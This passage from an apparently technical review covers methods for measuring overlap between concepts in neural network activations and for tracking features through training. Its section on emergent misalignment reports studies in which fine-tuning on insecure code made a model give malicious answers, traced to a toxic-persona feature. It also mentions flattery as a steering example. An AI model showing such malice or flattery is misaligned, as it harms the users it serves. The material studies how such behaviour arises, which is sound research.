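A wide layer makes the silhouette score poor even when the classes are easy to tell apart, and the simple scatter ratio has the same weakness. Both measures are therefore of little use for comparing layers of different widths. They are safer for tracking one layer over time, provided that the variance in irrelevant directions stays about the same.

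Sampling error in the centroids also inflates *D*. With 100 inputs per cluster and 4,096 units, as in the earlier example, clusters with a true *D* of 4 would appear to have a *D* of √(16 + 81.92) ≈ 9.9, which implies an error rate below one in a million instead of 2.3%. A more reliable method is to fit a readout, measure its error rate on held-out inputs and convert that rate to *D*. An error rate of 5%, for example, corresponds to a *D* of about 3.3. A poorly fitted readout will make *D* look too small, so the fitting settings and the number of inputs should stay the same across checkpoints.

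Automatic clusters can also reveal overlap between known classes. Nguyen and Kornblith used two scores to measure it. Purity is the accuracy of labeling every point with the most common class in its cluster. Adjusted mutual information measures how much information the clusters give about the classes, after subtracting what chance would produce. If two classes merge, both scores should fall. But purity also rises with the number of clusters, reaching 1 when every point is its own cluster, which is another reason to keep the number fixed.

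### Neural collapse

In classifiers trained for long enough, the overlap between regions can almost disappear. Papyan and colleagues saw clusters tighten in their image classifiers and called this neural collapse. They tracked it through what they called the terminal phase of training, which began when training accuracy reached 99.6% for ImageNet and 99.9% for the other datasets. During this phase, the weights of the final classifier also lined up with the cluster centroids.

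Once the overall mean is subtracted, all *C* centroids have the same length, and every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(*C* − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand. No arrangement of *C* directions can place every pair further apart. The directions are therefore not quite orthogonal, even when the regions no longer overlap at all.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the features of neural collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually during it. Two checkpoints of a healthy training run can therefore differ in overlap just because one is later. The similar term "model collapse" refers to a different phenomenon, the deterioration of generative models when they train on generated data (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

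Papyan and colleagues calculated these statistics on the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse did not carry over to test images in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had seen robustness and accuracy on new images improve as collapse progressed, but two trends in the same training run need not be causally related. The difference between training and test images is another reason to keep reference inputs out of the training data, because clusters of training images might tighten at every checkpoint while new images of the same classes overlap as much as before.

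Collapsed clusters can still contain structure. Nguyen and Kornblith cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who merged pairs of CIFAR-10 classes into broader ones and trained a network until its activations collapsed to the broad classes' centroids. Clustering the activations within each broad class still recovered the original classes. The differences between these original classes were small compared with the gaps between broad classes, so they would barely affect a scatter ratio computed for the broad classes.

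Language models do not meet the conditions for full collapse. They predict the next token, so every token in the vocabulary is a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, equally separated centroids would need at least 49,999 dimensions, but the layers of current models typically have only a few thousand. Tokens also differ widely in frequency, whereas Papyan and colleagues used classes of equal size. The training error cannot reach zero either, because the same text can continue in several ways. Clusters in a language model may tighten during training, but there is no reason to expect them to become equally spaced points. A language model fine-tuned to sort texts into a few categories comes closer to the original conditions.

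### Manifold capacity

Measuring overlap pair by pair becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of clusters. Manifold capacity, a measure from theoretical neuroscience, summarises how easily the clusters in a layer can be separated. A "manifold" here is the set of all points that a cluster covers. The capacity is the largest number of clusters per dimension for which, if the clusters are divided into two groups at random, a flat boundary usually exists that separates all the points in one group from all the points in the other.

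If every cluster is a single point, the capacity is 2, a classic result about random points. A layer with 4,096 dimensions can therefore handle about 8,192 of them. Clusters with some width are harder to separate. In the extreme case, each cluster stretches very far in *k* directions of its own, and a boundary can avoid cutting through it only by running parallel to all of them. With *P* clusters in *N* dimensions, this uses up *Pk* dimensions and leaves *N* − *Pk* in which to separate *P* centroids. Applying the result for points to the remaining dimensions gives

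*P* = 2(*N* − *Pk*), so *P*/*N* = 2/(1 + 2*k*).

With *k* = 2, the capacity is 0.4, and the layer can handle about 1,638 clusters instead of 8,192. Real clusters have limited width, so their capacity lies between these extremes, and researchers estimate it from the activations. Capacity also depends on whether the clusters stretch in the same directions. If they all stretch along the same two, a boundary has to run parallel to only those two, and the capacity stays close to 2.

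If capacity falls between checkpoints, the clusters have become harder to separate as a set, but the fall doesn't show which ones have merged. Because the measure averages over random groupings, it could also fall while the distinctions the network uses remain intact.

### Directions that are not orthogonal

Suppose two concepts have unit-length directions *u* and *v* with a cosine similarity of 0.3. If an input contains the first concept with strength *a* and the second with strength *b*, and the layer adds the two, its activation is *au* + *bv*. A readout for the first concept that takes the dot product with *u* gives *a* + 0.3*b*. When only the second concept is present, with strength 1, this readout gives 0.3 instead of 0, an error called interference.

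A network can filter out small amounts of interference. If the next step subtracts 0.3 and sets negative results to zero, a false reading of 0.3 disappears. A true reading of 1 falls to 0.7, and later weights can scale it back to 1. But when both concepts are present, the reading of 1.3 becomes 1 after the subtraction and 1.43 after the scaling, which is too high. Filtering also fails when many concepts are present at once. With eleven others, each with a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 at random, the typical interference is 0.3 × √11 ≈ 1, as large as the signal.

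Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, should work best when few features are present at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this on small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each network compressed a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then computed a reconstruction of the features, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature.

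With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on how often each feature was absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, so storing all five features was worth interference of about this size.

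The sign of the cosine matters too. Two features with opposite directions have a cosine of −1, but they interfere only when both are present and cancel each other out. When only one is present, the false reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Absolute and squared cosines don't distinguish opposite directions from identical ones, so it is better to save the signed values.

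Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turn these overlaps into a score for each feature. If *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²,

where the sum includes *i* itself. This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others, and they set it to 0 for a feature that the network does not store. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions. Two features of equal length with a cosine of 0.3, and no other overlaps, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.92. In an opposite pair, each has 1/2. In the pentagon, each has 2/5, which uses up both dimensions exactly.

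Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how an ideal network would divide its capacity among features. It would give each feature capacity until adding a little more would reduce the loss no more than adding the same amount to another feature. In their model, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis *k*, the average fourth power of a feature's value when its variance is 1. If *k* is 3 or less (it is 3 for a normal distribution), every feature gets either a full dimension or none. If *k* is larger, features share dimensions when their importance lies between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ, where the threshold λ depends on how many dimensions are available.

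Rare features have high kurtosis. A feature that takes the values +*s* and −*s* equally often on a fraction *q* of inputs, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/*q*. If it appears on 20% of inputs, its kurtosis is 5, and features like it share dimensions when their importance is between 0.5λ and λ. If it appears on 1%, its kurtosis is 100, and the range is about 0.02λ to λ. Further training on data where a concept is much more common could therefore change how much its direction overlaps with others. A fall in the concept's capacity may be part of how the network forgets it.

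These results come from very small models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real networks. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reliably changed the degree of superposition, so a matched control should use the same weight decay as the run under study.

### False overlap between directions

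The true feature directions in a real network are unknown, and the methods for estimating them can produce false overlap. One common mistake is to compute two concept directions from the same comparison inputs. Suppose neither concept affects the activations, so the centroids *m*_A and *m*_B and the comparison centroid *m*₀ differ only through sampling error. If each centroid comes from *n* inputs, the directions *m*_A − *m*₀ and *m*_B − *m*₀ both contain the error in *m*₀. Their expected dot product is trace(*C*)/*n*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, and the expected squared length of each is twice that, so their cosine similarity is about 0.5.

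Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.5 between two concepts would look like overwhelming evidence of a connection. Using separate comparison inputs for each concept removes the sampling error that shared inputs would add to both directions. It doesn't remove systematic differences, such as comparison texts that are all shorter than the texts for either concept, so the comparison inputs also have to match the concept inputs in everything except the concept itself.

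Sparse autoencoders can create overlap by splitting one feature into many. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained them on points around a circle. Two coordinates are enough to describe the circle, but the autoencoders kept improving their scores by dividing it among more and more dictionary items, each active on a shorter arc. If 24 items were spread evenly around the circle, neighbouring items would be 15° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Someone who assumed that each item was a separate concept would count dozens of overlapping concepts instead of one curved feature.

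In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, so many items went to a single curved feature that a dictionary of 100 million items covered only 3 million features. However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders divided the shape among only a few items. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is more typical of real networks. When two items have nearly parallel directions, the inputs that activate each are therefore worth checking. If those inputs form a smooth progression, such as successive days of the year, the items are probably pieces of one feature.

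### Features that fire on the same inputs

Two statistics describe how often features fire together. Lift divides the actual rate of firing together by the rate expected if the features were independent:

lift = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

Jaccard overlap is the share of inputs with at least one of the features that have both:

Jaccard = P(A and B) / P(A or B).

Suppose two features each fire on 1% of inputs and fire together on 0.5%. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.01% of inputs, so the lift is 0.5/0.01 = 50. At least one fires on 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5% of inputs, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

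The same Jaccard overlap can arise by chance. If two independent features each fire on half of all inputs, they fire together on 25% and at least one fires on 75%, so the Jaccard overlap is again 1/3, but the lift is 1. Lift, in turn, can be misleadingly large for rare features. If two features each fire on 10 of 100,000 inputs, a single shared input gives a lift of 1,000. Reporting both statistics and the number of shared inputs avoids these mistakes.

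Both also depend on the threshold for firing. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a strength of 1 in one concept produces a reading of 0.3 for the other. With a threshold of 0.2, this interference makes the second feature seem to fire every time the first does, even on inputs that show only the first concept. A simple precaution is to raise the threshold and check whether the lift persists.

Overlap between sets of neurons also needs a baseline. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, with the highest activations for each class in several datasets. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two sets chosen at random would overlap by about 30%, about half as much. But neurons that respond strongly to any English text would be in both sets even if they had nothing to do with sentiment. Wilam's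 comparison with repeat measurements of a single set gives a clearer upper reference point, and two unrelated sets of texts could give a lower one.

### Whether the model or the data causes the overlap

A lift of 50 between two features may come from the data rather than the network. Articles that mention December often mention Christmas, so accurate features for the two words should fire together. Researchers can check by calculating the lift twice, once from the features and once from labels that record which concepts each input contains. If both lifts are about 50, the overlap comes from the data. If the lift is 50 from the features but 1 from the labels, the overlap comes from the network or the method used to find the features.

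Another approach is to rebalance the inputs. In 100,000 inputs with the rates above, 500 contain both concepts, 500 contain only the first and 500 contain only the second. Adding 500 inputs that contain neither to these 1,500 gives a set in which the concepts are independent, so their lift is 1. If the features' lift on this set is well above 1, the cause must be something other than how often the concepts occur together.

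In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) created a setting where the true features are known. They divided Wikipedia text into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained networks like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress and recover these lists. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as researchers have also observed in real language models. But Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the word lists themselves, so the arrangement was already in the data before training.

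They argue that overlap between correlated features can be useful. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together, and a network stores both in one dimension, with a weight of 1/√2 each. When both are present, the reading for each is ½ + ½ = 1, which is correct, and half of it comes from interference by the other word. If "Christmas" appears alone, both readings are ½, which is too low for "Christmas" and too high for "December". The arrangement works as long as the words rarely appear apart, but it could start causing mistakes if they began to do so more often.

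Elhage and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Their networks tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions, placing them side by side only when there wasn't enough room, and merging them when there was even less. In one network, two sets of ten correlated features shared ten hidden units. The features within each set always fired together, yet their directions were almost orthogonal and so hardly overlapped. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, which gave them the largest overlap of all.

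Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments, correlated features still varied in many independent ways, whereas a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in real text. Layer size also matters. When the team trained networks on twelve features whose correlations formed a circle, the directions also formed a circle with fewer than six hidden units. The directions formed opposite pairs with six to ten units and were orthogonal with twelve. The correlations were the same throughout, so the angle between two directions is a poor guide to how often the features occur together.

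Weight decay pushed larger networks back towards the overlapping arrangement. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights. A network that stores each feature along its own direction of length 1, and filters out the interference, has a total squared length about equal to the number of features, here 10,000. A network that exploits the correlations needs a total equal only to the number of hidden units, here 1,000. The paper's evidence that related words cluster in such networks is weaker because it comes partly from UMAP plots, but the argument about weights does not depend on the plots.

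### Changing one concept to see whether another responds

Steering can establish that one concept influences another, which statistics about regions, directions and firing can't. The researcher adds a multiple of the first concept's direction *u* to the model's activations on inputs that don't show that concept, and checks whether the outputs associated with the second concept change. For example, if the concepts were refusal and flattery, the researcher would check whether strengthening refusal also changes how often the model flatters the user. The addition should be about as large as the concept's natural variation, since a much larger one could disrupt the model's behavior generally.

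The second concept has to be measured in the outputs, or at least several layers after the addition. At the layer where the addition is made, a readout along *v* will change by 0.3 times the size of the addition because the cosine is 0.3, so measuring there only repeats the measurement of the angle.

To help locate the cause, one can subtract 0.3*v* from *u*, which leaves a vector orthogonal to *v*. If adding this vector no longer changes the second concept's outputs, the overlap in direction probably caused the effect. If the outputs still change, later layers connect the concepts in some other way. Random directions can serve as a control, as in Sadeghi and Becker's steering experiments. The check is also worth running in reverse, because the first concept may influence the second but not vice versa.

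### Overlap as an explanation of emergent misalignment

Overlap between concepts, measured before training, might predict which behaviours will change together afterwards. Emergent misalignment is a natural test case, because fine-tuning on a narrow task changes behaviours that seem unrelated to it. If fine-tuning strengthens one concept by moving activations a distance ε along its direction *u*, the readout for any other concept with a direction *v* of length 1 changes by ε times the cosine between *u* and *v*. Concepts with a positive cosine should become stronger, those with a cosine of zero should stay the same, and those with a negative cosine should become weaker. On this account, a model trained to write insecure code becomes malicious in other contexts because the directions for insecure code and malice overlap.

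Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, point towards a somewhat different mechanism. They extended work by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features for "misaligned personas". A feature for a toxic persona controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would show that behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour.

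If one persona feature drives many harmful behaviours, they could change together even if their directions were orthogonal. A table of cosines between those directions would miss this shared cause. A shared cause is compatible with overlapping directions, since insecure code might activate the persona feature because their directions overlap. But even if a feature's activation predicts misalignment after fine-tuning, that is not evidence that angles measured before fine-tuning would have predicted it.

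OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identifies features that work against misalignment. The original search examined the features whose activations increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. If misalignment also depends on helpful-assistant features becoming weaker, this search would miss part of the cause, so the comparison should also include the features whose activations decreased most.

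A direct test of the overlap account would measure the cosines before fine-tuning and use them to rank a range of behaviours. It would then compare that ranking with the changes after fine-tuning, minus the changes in a matched control. It would also need to rule out the possibility that behaviours change together only because they often appear together in ordinary text. The most informative pairs would have either a high lift and a cosine near zero, or a high cosine and a lift near 1.

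## Following single features and directions through training

A researcher has to find the same feature at two checkpoints to say whether it grew stronger or weaker during training. This is easy for a cluster of labelled inputs, because the label fixes which activations to compare. The features a sparse autoencoder finds have no labels, and a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next.

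Part of the difficulty is that the order of items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is arbitrary. Swapping items 7 and 4,000, together with their encoder and decoder weights, leaves every reconstruction the same. Each autoencoder starts training from random weights, so item 7 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with item 7 at another. Matching items by their behaviour would solve this if both dictionaries contained the same features, but often they don't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that when Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from a Llama model with different random seeds, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. If a feature is missing from the later dictionary, the network may have lost it, or that dictionary may have divided up the same activations differently.

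### Matching separately trained dictionaries

The most direct solution is to train a new sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint and then pair up the features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, named after their numbers of parameters. They used four layers of each model and seven checkpoints, from the untrained network to the last step, 143,000. For each pair of successive checkpoints, the matching has four steps:

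1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
2. Calculate the correlation *r* between every old feature's list of strengths and every new feature's list.
3. Pair the features one to one so that the correlations add up to the largest possible total (Hungarian assignment).
4. Accept a pair only if *r* is at least 0.5. Features in accepted pairs are "stable", old features without a partner have "died", and new features without a partner are "born".

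Suppose old feature A has correlations of 0.9 with new feature 1 and 0.8 with new feature 2, while old feature B has correlations of 0.7 and 0.1 with them. Matching the best pair first joins A to 1 and leaves B with 2, for a total of 1.0. Hungarian assignment joins A to 2 and B to 1, for a total of 1.5. With the threshold of 0.5, the first method gives one stable feature, one death and one birth, while the second gives two stable features. The result also depends on the threshold, since a gradually changing feature counts as stable at a correlation of 0.51 but as a death and a birth at 0.49.

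Stecher and colleagues found that most of the turnover came early. Births per training step fell about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training. A small group of features, which they call carriers, stayed stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. The smaller model had 51 carriers, 37 of which were present by step 1,000, and the larger model had 49, 29 of which were present by then. At that step, the smaller model could barely predict text. Its loss was above 5 nats, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability below 0.7%, compared with about 5.5% at the end of training.

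The rate per step exaggerates the early turnover, because the gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps to as many as 40,000. The second gap is 9,000 steps long, so if every comparison of two dictionaries produced the same number of false births, the rate would fall ninefold from the first gap to the second even if the network hadn't changed.

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter by removing all of them at once, at all four layers, and measuring the increase in loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of other features. Some of these ranked as high as the carriers in a hierarchy but had not persisted, and the rest came from the bottom. A feature ranks above others in this hierarchy when those others fire mostly on a subset of its tokens.

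| Features removed | Pythia-160M, increase in nats | Pythia-410M, increase in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Equally high in the hierarchy, not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the smaller model, the 95% intervals for the first two rows overlap widely (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90), so the evidence that persistence matters comes mainly from the larger model. The damage was also very uneven among the smaller model's carriers. Removing 19 that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to broken characters or fragments of East Asian text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, including a clear feature for sentence openings such as "Although" and "However", raised it by 0.001.

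The carriers' firing patterns were largely settled by step 1,000, but their decoder vectors, which they add to the reconstruction, still pointed in directions almost unrelated to their final ones. Putting the step-1,000 vectors back into the finished autoencoders did about as much damage as removing the carriers. Stecher and colleagues conclude that training fixes a feature's function first and its direction later. A rotation of the whole layer would produce the same result without changing the features' positions relative to one another. Procrustes alignment could show how much of the change in direction comes from such a rotation.

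A classifier that used only firing patterns at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above a non-carrier about 80% of the time, but it was less reliable for picking out individual carriers. In the smaller model, only 4 of the 37 features it rated most likely to be carriers were carriers.

### Births and deaths that come from the dictionary

Since dictionaries differ between random seeds, some births and deaths will appear even in a network that has stopped changing. In five models, including Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that two dictionaries for the same finished network shared between 47% and 63% of their features. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other dictionary. If each new dictionary recovered a random 60% of the previous one's features, 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% would survive five comparisons and the rest would seem to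 have died.

Features are not equally likely to recur, so the survivors may simply be the ones that sparse autoencoders find most reliably. In the smaller Pythia model, 43% of the quarter of features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Broad features may last longer in the network, or they may be easier to find again. (The 43% amounts to about 340 features, far more than the 51 carriers, so carriers probably also had to be high in the hierarchy.)

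The features that look most important can be less likely than random ones to reappear in a second run. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. They trace this to massive activations, enormous values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lay along a single direction.

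A three-dimensional example shows how this causes problems for a sparse autoencoder. Suppose the first axis is the dominant direction and the activation is (8, 0, 0). One dictionary might reconstruct it from the vectors (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and another from (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6), with each vector at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but each vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with either vector in the other dictionary, so none of the features count as shared. Removing (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the first reconstruction leaves (4, −3, 0), which halves the dominant component and adds a false value of −3 along the second axis. In four models, this false part alone accounted for at least 88% of the damage from removing such features.

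Training an autoencoder that keeps the *K* largest strengths doesn't favour any one of these solutions, because it limits how many features are active but not how strong they are. A penalty on the total strength would favour a single vector, (1, 0, 0), with strength 8 over a pair with a total of 10. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. Removing the dominant component before training the autoencoder, and adding it back to the output, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, though, the share stayed between 44% and 68%.

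Stecher and colleagues also kept the *K* largest strengths, and one of their models was Pythia-160M, in which Delisle and Tan found that only 9% of the top 50 features recurred. The conditions for the problem seem to have been present, since Stecher and colleagues measured an average activation length of 18 and a largest single value of 290 at layer 5 of the finished model. Some of the costly carriers that were hard to interpret may therefore exist only to rebuild the dominant component. This is an inference, because Delisle and Tan compared seeds on finished models and used different text. Repeating the matching with the dominant component removed would test it.

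Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and the larger model's gap between carriers and non-persistent features appeared every time. However, the carriers could be different features in each run, even if their number is similar.

A better control is to train two dictionaries with different seeds on the same checkpoint and match them as if they came from successive checkpoints. Suppose 55% of features match in this test and 40% match between real checkpoints. If dictionary seeds and changes in the network cause mismatches independently, the network kept 0.40/0.55 ≈ 73% of its features. Turnover would then be about 27%, rather than the 60% implied by the raw match rate.

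Even a large drop in the number of active features can be partly an artefact of the autoencoder. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. The layer's activations now varied along far fewer dimensions, but the autoencoder had also stopped working there. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. Giving the autoencoder ten times as much training produced 38 active features instead of 37. The count fell because the autoencoder's dictionary no longer suited the layer, so the drop doesn't show that the model lost 573 concepts.

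### Continuing one dictionary

Another approach is to start each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one, so item 7 in the new autoencoder begins as item 7 from the old one. Xu, Huang and colleagues introduced this method as SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). It relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. They show that one training step moves an activation by at most η*LG*, where η is the learning rate, *G* limits the size of the gradient and *L* limits how fast the activation changes with the weights. But many of the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the limit on movement between them is 1,000 times as large.

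The method takes little compute. For Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. Xu and colleagues also applied it to Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and to two reproductions of GPT-2.

They found that features for single tokens, such as "century", existed before training, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. To measure this, they took the 25 inputs that activated a feature most at the final checkpoint. At each checkpoint, they calculated the average cosine similarity between these inputs' activations and subtracted the average for random inputs. For concept features, this difference started low, rose and then levelled off. Some of the rise comes from the method, because choosing inputs by their activations at the final checkpoint favours high similarity there.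 Repeating the measurement with inputs chosen at an earlier checkpoint would show how much of the rise this explains.

Xu and colleagues found that decoder vectors kept changing direction after the features' meanings had settled, as Stecher and colleagues also found with separate dictionaries. Xu and colleagues judged the meanings by reading the inputs that activated each feature most. They did not test whether the features affected the model's outputs.

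Inheriting weights could make features look more continuous than they are. As a check, Xu and colleagues worked backwards from the final autoencoder and saw the same overall pattern, which makes it unlikely that early features had used up the dictionary's capacity. But both versions inherit weights, so neither shows what would happen without inheritance. Applying both separate training and inheritance to the same checkpoints would give a rough range for the true turnover, because separate training tends to exaggerate it and inheritance tends to hide it.

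Xu and colleagues also saw some items keep the same number but shift from one meaning to another, which could mean that the feature changed or that a new one replaced it. In the smaller GPT-2 reproduction, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking. They recommend the method for studying general patterns and do not claim that it follows every feature reliably.

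### Training one crosscoder over several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow the learning of grammar. For an input with activation *x*_c at checkpoint *c*, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths and a separate reconstruction for each checkpoint:

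*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *E*_c *x*_c + *b*), and *x̂*_c = *D*_c *f* + *b*_c.

The encoder matrix *E*_c and decoder matrix *D*_c belong to checkpoint *c*. Each feature therefore has one strength per input but a different decoder vector at each checkpoint. If a feature's vectors at two checkpoints are *d*₁ and *d*₂, its relative decoder norm is

‖*d*₂‖ / (‖*d*₁‖ + ‖*d*₂‖).

Dividing a feature's norm at the later checkpoint by the sum of its norms at both checkpoints gives 0 if the feature exists only at the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 if it is equally strong at both, and 1 if it exists only at the later one. A feature with a norm of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one has a ratio of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so it is stronger at the later checkpoint.

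The measure depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in length between checkpoints and nothing else changes, a feature with norms of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.67 instead of 0.5. Rescaling each checkpoint's activations to the same average length prevents this.

The training objective can also exaggerate differences, because it penalises the size of each feature's contribution at every checkpoint. Suppose a feature contributes an amount *A* to the activations that contain it. With a penalty weight of 1, the crosscoder learns the contribution *c* that minimises (*A* − *c*)² + *c*, which is *A* − 0.5, or zero if *A* is below 0.5. True contributions of 0.6 at the early checkpoint and 1.4 at the later one become 0.1 and 0.9, so the relative decoder norm rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A feature that is weak at the early checkpoint can therefore appear completely new at the later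 one.

A large decoder vector also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated each feature's effect on choosing the correct verb form, as in "The keys are" rather than "The keys is". The effect is the change in log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(correct) when the feature's strength is set to zero. Their relative indirect effect replaces the two norms in the formula above with the absolute sizes of this effect at the two checkpoints. With effects of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.25. Effects of 0.3 and −0.3 give 0.5, which looks like a shared feature. The signs are worth keeping because they show that this feature helps at one checkpoint and harms at the other.

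One study used crosscoders, most of them trained on three checkpoints at a time, to compare features in models with about a billion parameters from three families, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. In Pythia, accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, many important features responded to particular word pieces, such as "-ans". Features that became important later responded to broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. This shift continued up to the last checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off long before. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, some features for single languages were replaced by shared ones, mostly among languages with Latin script.

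The effects on outputs make these features more convincing than ones identified only by reading examples. But Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which they acknowledge does not guarantee causation. They also trained crosscoders with three random seeds, and most reconstructions raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats. The reconstructions are therefore consistently good, but two equally good crosscoders can still contain different features.

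Judging a feature by its effects on outputs can also make it seem to appear later than it does. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that a model's output matrix, which converts its last activations into scores for tokens, is also still being trained. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored "is" above "are". When they applied the final checkpoint's output matrix to the same activation, "are" scored higher.

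He and colleagues found that Pythia's output matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens fall on either side of this period, at about 0.35% and 1.4%. Some features that seem to become important between these checkpoints may already have been present at the first, before the output matrix could use them. Fitting a linear readout to the early activations would help to distinguish these features from ones that formed between the checkpoints.

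### Features that fade or that later layers misread

Crosscoders can also help explain forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the result of feature vectors rotating or changing length. Either change can reduce a feature's capacity, which is the share of a dimension dedicated to it, or cause later layers to read it incorrectly.

If a feature's vector rotates without moving closer to any others, the feature keeps its capacity. Realigning the later layers then fixes their misreading of the feature, just as refitting a readout does after a rotation.

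Fading is harder to repair when features overlap, because a later layer that amplifies the faded feature also amplifies the interference. In the earlier example, two features with a cosine of 0.3 each had a capacity of 0.92. If one shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.25²/(0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.74, while the other's rises to 0.98.

Masip and colleagues used a simple model to work out when this happens. The network adds up its feature vectors φᵢ, weighted by their strengths *f*ᵢ, and predicts *ŷ* = *w* · Σ*f*ᵢφᵢ. For a target *y* and a loss of ½(*ŷ* − *y*)², the gradient with respect to φᵢ is (*ŷ* − *y*)*f*ᵢ*w*. If a feature never fires during a new task, *f*ᵢ is zero, so the gradient doesn't move the vector, although weight decay can still shrink it. If the feature fires but the new task uses it differently or not at all, training can turn or shrink the vector. In simulations,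 forgetting was worst when the old features fired during new tasks that didn't need them. Adding layers or outputs that use the same features made forgetting worse.

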